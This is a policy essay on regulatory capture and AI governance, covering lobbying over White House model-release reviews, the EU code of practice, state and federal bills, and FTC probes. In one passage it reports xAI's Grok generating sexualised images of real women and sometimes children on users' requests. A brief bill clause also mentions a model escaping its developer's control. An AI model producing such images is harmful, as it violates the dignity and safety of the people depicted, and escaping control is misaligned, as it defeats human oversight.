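The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its best-known form in 1971. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* quotes his description of the power of the state as a "potential resource or threat to every industry". A government can pay subsidies or keep out competitors. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise to get such favours, while millions of consumers who each lose a little mostly won't organise to oppose them. Stigler therefore expected industries to acquire regulation and have it run for their benefit.

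He also thought researchers could infer a policy's real purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any policy benefits somebody, so a search for winners nearly always succeeds. They ask anyone alleging capture to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, in terms that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
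3. Show that the industry intended this, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss's best example is the board that regulated American airlines until the 1980s, and even there they consider the proof of the industry's role incomplete. They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefits of regulation. They call capture "corrosive" when it loosens rules that protect the public, whereas Stigler mostly worried about rules that keep competitors out.

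Influence can also be less deliberate. The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) points to officials' reliance on industry for data and the social background they share with business elites. Officials reviewing AI models must likewise rely on labs for much of what they know. But by Carpenter and Moss's standard, a shared outlook counts as capture only if companies set out to create it and the public suffers. Reiss (2012) argues that the word "capture" stigmatises close relationships that can improve regulation. CAISI's work with Anthropic on Fable 5's safeguards could be an example of capture or of such a beneficial relationship.

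### Adding a third party

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is tripartism, which brings a public-interest group into the negotiations. In their article *Tripartism*, they argue that officials and firms that deal with each other repeatedly can learn to cooperate, but the same familiarity lets them trade favours at the public's expense. Governments can rotate officials, limit their discretion or make one agency cover several industries, but these measures hinder honest cooperation as well as corrupt bargains.

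Tripartism keeps the relationship between regulator and firm but adds a watchdog group, which gets all the information the regulator has and the same power to take the firm to court.

To illustrate how this changes the incentives with made-up numbers, suppose, as in the enforcement game above, that a firm gets 3 from complying and 5 from evading the rules under a lenient official. The official gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if the firm takes advantage. The firm could evade the rules and offer the official a future job that lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the official's by 4. Both would then get 4 instead of the 3 they get from honest cooperation, and the public would be worse off.

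If the group discovers the bargain and prosecutes, the firm gets 1 instead of 5 and has still paid for the job. If this happens with probability *p*, the firm's expected payoff is 5(1 − *p*) + *p* − 1, or 4 − 4*p*. That is less than the 3 it gets from complying once *p* exceeds one quarter, so even a fairly unreliable watchdog can make the bargain unprofitable.

The firm might also try to capture the group, and in this example it could afford to pay anything less than 1 for the group's silence. Ayres and Braithwaite would let other groups compete for the seat, so that a firm that buys off one group may soon have to buy off its replacement. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that this is probably not enough, because Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how many subtle ways interest groups can influence policy. A group can also be too zealous. In Scholz's pollution example, the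 regulator did better by accepting a change the law didn't require than by insisting on the filter the law required. A group that treated every such concession as corruption would block good bargains along with bad ones, and Ayres and Braithwaite accept that some forms of capture are desirable.

No outside group had this role in the 2026 release reviews. Classified tests are an obstacle, but most members of the committee that studied encryption policy in the 1990s had security clearances. A few representatives of an outside group could presumably get them too.

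### Who shaped the release reviews?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details of the White House framework before the briefing on August 4, according to Semafor, so the big labs didn't all write it. But they did see it before anyone else outside the government. Gao (2026), of the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that more than ten companies attended the briefing, including Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia.

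Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source companies were mostly left out. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework.

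The exemption for open models complicates this complaint. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the reviews would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. So the companies with the best access would also carry most of the burden, and some open-model developers, such as Nvidia and Meta, were also present. The disadvantage falls mainly on a small company building a closed model that might soon qualify for review. It can't plan for a review it hasn't read about, and industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky.

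The lobbying before Trump postponed the executive order in May is better evidence of influence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks all spoke with Trump between the night of May 20 and the next morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had reportedly indicated earlier that week that he wouldn't oppose the order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Politico report that Sacks then told Trump the voluntary reviews could become a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could make them mandatory. Musk denied any influence and said he spoke to Trump only after the president had declined to sign.

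This episode meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test. If the public interest means what voters want, there is evidence that it favoured government testing before release, which 79 percent of Republican voters supported in a poll by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group. The order then moved toward what critics wanted, as the access period fell from 90 days to 30. Sacks clearly meant to stop or weaken the order.

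But the poll didn't ask how long a review should take, and a shorter one may serve the public better if it gets security tools to defenders sooner. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", so he might have cut the order back anyway. The industry was also divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the reviews. If this was capture, it was corrosive capture by one part of the industry against another. The final framework may not cover SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI) or Meta, though perhaps only because their closed models were less capable.

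OpenAI also sought influence, but more openly. After Trump signed the order, Altman asked officials to disclose more about how they test models and to give OpenAI a larger role in shaping the process, according to the Miami Herald's *White House order aims to promote artificial intelligence innovation and security*. More disclosure would help every lab, but a larger role for OpenAI would help OpenAI most.

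### Can a company profit from a rival's punishment?

OpenAI gained from the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic, signing its own agreement within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed (Fortune, 2026). By September, Pentagon staff were using OpenAI's models for work previously done with Claude. These gains alone don't show capture in Stigler's sense, in which firms seek regulation for their own benefit. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI asked for the sanctions, and it told the government that it opposed them. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic's lawsuit.

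Officials also seem to have treated similar products differently in the spring, which helped OpenAI whether or not anyone intended it to. Kahn reported that they stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos Preview but didn't apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

A published standard would make it harder to use the government against a competitor. The Fable 5 controls began with a report from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and had little reason to want the model shut down. But the episode showed every other company that reporting a jailbreak might get a rival's product withdrawn.

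### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature", 404 Media reported. Sacks, then still in the White House, responded that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The theory is that Anthropic exaggerates AI's dangers to win rules that it can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't.

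Clark called the attack "perplexing". A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) pointed to SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

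Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Amodei defended Anthropic on X, writing that it tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Sacks then objected that a federal regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) largely sided with Amodei in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, noting that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food-safety rules that big chains can follow more easily.

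In July, Amodei called for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, including open ones, with exemptions for less capable models from startups and universities (Quartz, 2026). The exemptions are a fairly good answer to the claim about startups, but they are less reassuring about Anthropic's more serious competitors. A well-funded newcomer would lose its exemption just as it began to threaten Anthropic. Open developers would find some safety requirements especially hard to meet, because they can't withdraw a model or add filters once people have downloaded it.

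That would benefit Anthropic commercially, but it would also follow from an honest belief that such models are dangerous. Anthropic has also lost Pentagon business over its use limits. The federal government hasn't adopted the mandatory testing Anthropic wants, so the accusation so far fails the second part of the test. AT&T's safety claims kept out competitors for decades because nobody checked them properly. Independently testing labs' claims about dangerous models would protect better than guessing at the labs' motives.

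### When the government bends the companies

Stigler saw the state as both a resource and a threat to industry. An administration can use contracts, investigations or release reviews to make companies serve its political interests, which is roughly the reverse of capture. Judge Lin found that officials punished Anthropic for its speech, which would be this kind of abuse, though the D.C. Circuit saw no such motive.

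Milder pressure may be more common. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of "ideological neutrality". In his October statement, Amodei listed Anthropic's points of agreement with Trump and cited a conservative think tank's finding that Anthropic's main model was less politically biased than most competitors' models. There is nothing wrong with answering an accusation, but a lab that feared for its contracts could also quietly adjust how its model discusses politics, and users would have trouble noticing.

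This possibility makes political spending harder to interpret. By early 2026, disclosures and the groups' own announcements included:

- **Federal lobbying in 2025:** about $26 million by Meta, and about $3 million each by OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **Leading the Future:** $125 million raised in 2025. This political committee opposes strict state AI laws, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
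- **Meta's own political committees:** $65 million, mainly for state elections.
- **Public First Action:** $20 million from Anthropic. This group supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.
- **MAGA Inc., Trump's main political committee:** $25 million from Brockman and his wife.

Leading the Future had several times as much money as Anthropic gave its allies, so if spending decided the outcome, the rules would probably be weaker. But someone who donates to a president's political committee may want to influence him, want to avoid his displeasure, or simply agree with him. Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence of what the donor meant to achieve, which the size of a donation doesn't provide.

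### Is a joint slowdown an illegal agreement?

Labs could also restrict competition by agreeing with one another. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development for safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

On September 18, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, seeking to represent paying customers nationwide. They argue that a coordinated slowdown reduces the value of subscriptions and breaks antitrust law (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the coordination began earlier, citing a July statement by senior employees of several labs about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

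The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The second concession follows Supreme Court rulings since 1961 that competitors may generally lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals or customers. Antitrust law therefore permits the kind of joint lobbying that worried Stigler, but can punish competitors for privately agreeing to the same restriction.

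The plaintiffs would need to show that the companies agreed to something, since publicly praising a proposal is not a commitment to carry it out. Still, their concern is reasonable. A joint slowdown could reduce a real danger and also spare the leading labs the cost of racing each other, and outsiders couldn't easily tell which purpose had shaped its terms. In the essay, Amodei acknowledged the legal problem and asked the government to mediate the labs' discussions "or at least enable" them. Official supervision would help only if the officials could judge the safety claims themselves.

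### Does publicity protect the public?

Publicity can undo a private bargain. In 1962, the thalidomide story revived Senator Kefauver's drug bill, and newspapers could show readers a written bill and a sympathetic official. Reporters revealed the May 2026 calls to Trump within about a day, but he still signed a weaker order than the one he had declined to sign. The public hadn't seen an official text of the order he declined.

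Publicity also favours people who already have an audience. Musk owns the social network where much of this argument took place, and Amodei can get an answer from three rival executives in a day. A small developer has neither advantage. So open conflict is probably better at exposing secret favours than at giving everyone an equal say.

Formal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft and must consider comments from anyone, doesn't give everyone an equal say either. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but not other commenters. Businesses may have sent more useful information, so this is evidence of influence but not necessarily of capture.

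In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters examined 90 air-pollution rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. They found that industry's advantage over public-interest groups was much larger in the private stage, before the agency published a draft, than during public comment. In the private stage, the agency had an average of 84 informal contacts per rule with industry and less than one with public-interest groups. Industry later sent about 81 percent of the public comments and public-interest groups sent 4 percent, a ratio of roughly 20 to 1. The White House framework has had only a private stage.

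The FDA shows how an agency can depend on an industry and still keep some independence. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return it has agreed to target dates for its decisions. The fees now cover about two thirds of its spending on human drugs, and it renegotiates the targets with industry every five years. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, though the FDA disputed the data. Patients had also demanded faster reviews, so the deadlines didn't serve only the companies. Carpenter and Moss report that capture of the FDA is far from complete.

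Congress requires the FDA to consult patient and consumer groups about the fee programme and to publish minutes of its negotiations with industry. Anthropic's promise of computing power for government research could create a similar but smaller dependence, since officials who need a lab's computers may hesitate to restrict its next model. No comparable statute requires those officials to publish what they negotiate in return.

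## What changes when the rules are written first?

Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in 2023 under a law that had applied across the European Union for nearly five years. Several governments also relied on existing law in early 2026, when xAI's chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images of real people. These cases help show whether writing the rules first makes a dispute narrower and easier to review, or only slower.

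### Italy and ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, the Italian authority, known as the Garante, told OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI hadn't explained how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about real people and that OpenAI didn't check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

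Up to this point the case looked much like the Commerce Department's action against Fable 5. The order took effect before OpenAI had had a hearing, and the company complied by cutting off everyone in Italy. But within two weeks the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had until April 30 to:

- explain on its website what data it used and why
- base its training on users' consent or on its own "legitimate interest", rather than on its contract with users
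- let people object to the use of their data, and have false statements about them corrected or deleted, even if they had never used ChatGPT
- ask users to confirm their age

A stronger age check could wait until the end of September. OpenAI restored the service on April 28.

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks and Fable 5 for 18 days, so the written law didn't end the dispute sooner, but it limited what the Garante could ask for. Each of its conditions matched a duty in data protection law, whereas Anthropic promised the government computing power for research around the time it got Fable 5 back. Other companies could also read the Garante's list and fix the same problems before they received an order.

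The penalty came much later, in December 2024, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI appealed, saying the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. The court's review came almost three years after the original order and long after OpenAI had changed its product.

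### Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

On January 9, X restricted the feature to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and the Philippines followed. On January 12 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act. Two days later X said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing for any user, and would block users from generating such images where they are illegal. The three Asian countries restored access within a few weeks. On January 26 the European Commission opened an investigation under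 the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their features.

X therefore changed Grok before either regulator had decided anything. The possible fines, up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue in Britain and 6 percent in the EU, presumably helped, as did the blocks and the bad publicity, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. Journalists could still get Grok to produce such images after X's announcement. The slower legal process matters more at that stage because a company can't end it with an announcement. In March a Dutch court ordered xAI to stop producing the images in the Netherlands or pay €100,000 a day.

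The British law also had a gap. Ofcom could investigate X, where people were sharing the images, but said it had no power over the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. Parliament had designed the act mainly for search engines and services where users share content with each other. Ministers then promised to extend the act to chatbots.

In both cases the law narrowed the argument to particular duties, but it did not stop officials from acting abruptly. The Grok dispute was also easier than the American ones because almost nobody defended the images. Elon Musk, who owns xAI and X, accused the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship, but X didn't argue that it should be allowed to produce images that undressed strangers.

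### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act is a closer match for the American disputes over releases because it applies to the models themselves. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. These duties are broad, so the act provides for a code of practice that explains how a company can meet them.

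The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Around a thousand people from labs, universities, civil society and governments took part. The experts published three drafts for comment between November 2024 and March 2025. The final text came out on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties began.

A lab that signs the code's safety chapter writes its own framework, setting out what level of risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. It sends the framework to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each new model. It must also report serious incidents, within two days in the worst cases. The lab therefore decides much of the substance, but an official can examine it.

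By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

Meta refused as publicly as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but the consequences were much milder, and Meta knew them beforehand. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must still comply with the act. It has to show in some other way that it complies, and can expect more requests for information. Because these consequences were already set, nobody had to decide under a deadline how to respond to a refusal.

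The Commission used the first year to work with signatories who hadn't yet met every commitment. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. An American lab that releases a model in Europe can now look up most of what officials will ask about it, but it can't do the same in the United States because the White House hasn't published its framework.

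### California and New York

Two American states have taken a similar approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York amended its RAISE Act in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, but kept a shorter incident-reporting deadline of 72 hours. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

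CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the states and abroad, that labs should adopt and publish safety frameworks. California can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, which makes the lab's promises enforceable. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the maximum penalties under the state laws at between $1 million and $3 million, which is small for companies the size of frontier labs.

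Neither state can hold back a model's release. The laws' definition of catastrophic risk may also miss AI-assisted hacking, the danger that most worried officials in 2026. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both laws count only death, injury or damage from a "single incident". A model that helped criminals carry out thousands of small hacks could do great harm even if no single hack met the definition.

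California may soon go further. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes recommendations the state released in November 2026, which include state-set baseline safety standards and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere, which is likely because the main American labs are based there.

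### What could be settled in advance on military use

The nearest thing to a prior standard on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that OpenAI's contract relies on. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must pass realistic tests, including of how it behaves against an enemy trying to confuse it. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. As under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael is one of the officials who conduct the first review.

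The directive exempts some systems from senior review, such as those that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles under human supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The word "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and the policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It also doesn't cover surveillance or set a reliability standard that a general-purpose model must meet before it can control a weapon. The tests should settle claims like Amodei's that Claude wasn't ready, but the Pentagon runs them and decides whether the results are good enough.

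Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. These restrictions are close to Anthropic's two limits, but they would apply whichever lab supplied the model. If the bill became law, labs would not need to write such limits into their contracts, and the Pentagon could no longer complain that a company was making the decision.

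The annual defence authorisation bill is the obvious place for such a provision, since Congress passes one every year. The Congressional Record shows that Schiff, a California Democrat, and Banks, an Indiana Republican, submitted an AI amendment to S. 4784, the Senate's bill for fiscal year 2027. The amendment covers collaboration on "adversarial threats and AI security risks", and its definitions refer to antitrust law, which suggests that it is meant to help companies share information about attacks. Such sharing is useful, but it has little to do with how the Pentagon may use a model.

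### Three bills on model releases

Congress has moved further on releases. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a long draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode so many state laws. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), these could have included all three state laws on frontier developers, the third of which is in Illinois. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the sponsors introduced the draft's core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, only seven weeks after publishing the draft.

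Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not yet formally supported the new version. Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

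| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops a model | An emergency order over an imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | Lack of the approval that every advanced model needs before release | A finding that it is unacceptably dangerous, or an emergency order |
| Who tests it | Private organisations licensed by the government | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the labs |
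| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | The new Commerce regulator | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Timing | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days (July text) | Approval comes before release | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

The July version of FRONTIER gives the fullest picture of how a written procedure might have changed the Fable 5 dispute. Under Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could restrict a model if it posed an imminent risk of contributing materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to come about in one of three ways:

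- The model helps someone develop or release a weapon, including a cyber weapon, and the help isn't otherwise publicly available.
- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The Commerce Department would have struggled to meet this standard in June, since Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5's help was "otherwise publicly available". The bill would also have required Commerce to notify Anthropic and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. The order would have had to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.

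A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and could be renewed only with new findings. The Fable 5 controls ended before either limit would have applied. The developer could request an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, then challenge it in the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. That court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, but this statute would explicitly put the burden on the government.

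The public would learn less than the developer would. Large labs would have to publish their safety frameworks and edited versions of their annual audits, but the summary provides for sending each emergency order to Congress, not for publishing it.

The July text also made this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not have prevented the request to OpenAI, because officials could still ask a lab to wait and, if it refused, cite some other ground, such as export policy. MONITOR deals with that problem by requiring approval every time. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Labs would lose the theoretical freedom to refuse but would gain a decision they could cite.

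The SAFE AI draft covers more than release. Government evaluators would test models before a lab used them internally, and officials could limit how fast a lab's models improve or require human oversight of AI that does AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. The sponsors promise "due process" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and Jacobs says the emergency power targets models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Those words would need a definition at least as precise as FRONTIER's to give a court much guidance.

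None of the three seems likely to have prevented the Pentagon dispute. They regulate labs, not the Pentagon, and FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk expressly excludes lawful federal activity.

Passage is also uncertain. By September the July bill was waiting in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Senate negotiators were then working on a bill that Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) says would impose a duty of care on AI firms but override state laws. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next one, which Democrats will control. Meanwhile, the executive branch keeps acting without a statute.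 Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

A government can also regulate a new product through old laws that apply to every business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

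The FTC is relying on its power over "unfair or deceptive" practices. This standard was set in advance, though it is very general. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Decades of cases have partly clarified these terms, and a company can challenge the FTC's demands and final orders in court.

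The law against deceptive claims works better for judging what a lab has told the public than for deciding whether a model is safe to release. If a lab advertises a safeguard that it doesn't have, the FTC can show that the claim was false. But the law doesn't specify how good a model's safeguards must be, and a lab may find out only after it has released the model. The law may also reward labs for saying little, because detailed safety commitments give the FTC more to compare with a lab's conduct. Laws such as SB 53 reduce that problem by requiring every large lab to publish its commitments.

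Such a broad power is also easy to use selectively. Anthropic was already in court with the administration when the investigation began, and said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. The subpoena to OpenAI makes simple retaliation less likely, but outsiders can't rule it out until the FTC says what it thinks the companies did wrong.

### Obsolete, vague or written by the labs

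People who doubt that Congress can write good rules for AI often say that the rules will become outdated as the technology changes. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases, "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He supports the FRONTIER Act because it relies on competing private verifiers who can update their methods. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* likewise praises the bill for licensing verifiers rather than fixing technical standards in law.

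This is a good answer for the tests, but the July bill still fixed some details that could become outdated. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials could raise that threshold, but the bill's summary doesn't mention lowering it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law. The problem with the SAFE AI draft is its 18-month delay, which is about six times as long as a rival may need to match the best model. The draft gives officials emergency powers immediately, which makes the wait less dangerous, but the country would again rely on case-by-case orders until the delay ended.

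Flexible laws are usually vague. Under FRONTIER, verifiers must judge whether a lab has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Two honest experts could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises how little the bill specifies about the office that would have to work out such details. The Bureau of AI objects that using emergency powers depends on recognising an imminent catastrophe, when nobody has said what evidence would count.

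Vague rules won't prevent disputes. In the Italian case, OpenAI and the Garante were still fighting over the fine years later. But even a vague rule can set out who decides, what they must show and how long an order lasts, which were among the main things missing in June. Officials can then fill in the details. FRONTIER's July text, for example, gave the new Commerce office 180 days to write minimum requirements for labs' frameworks, after public notice and comment.

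The objection that the labs will end up writing the rules is harder to answer. Politico reported in October that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Labs could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

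Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The second complaint also partly applies to FRONTIER, whose July text had a similar trigger and closed off other routes. Any law that protects labs from arbitrary orders takes some power from officials. But Anthropic was privately asking for protection from the kind of order it had just received. Its spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals the company had been advocating since June.

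Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked Congress in a September letter to Senate leaders to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards (ARI (2026)). Labs must still supply much of the technical knowledge, as AT&T did for the telephone rules, but they needn't choose or pay the people who judge them. Schiff called for "truly independent monitors" inside the companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier labs, having the government test models could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

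Requiring tests before models are released would take money. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. CAISI's budget is $15 million, which Third Way, in *Check Before Launch*, considers too small for it to assess models systematically.
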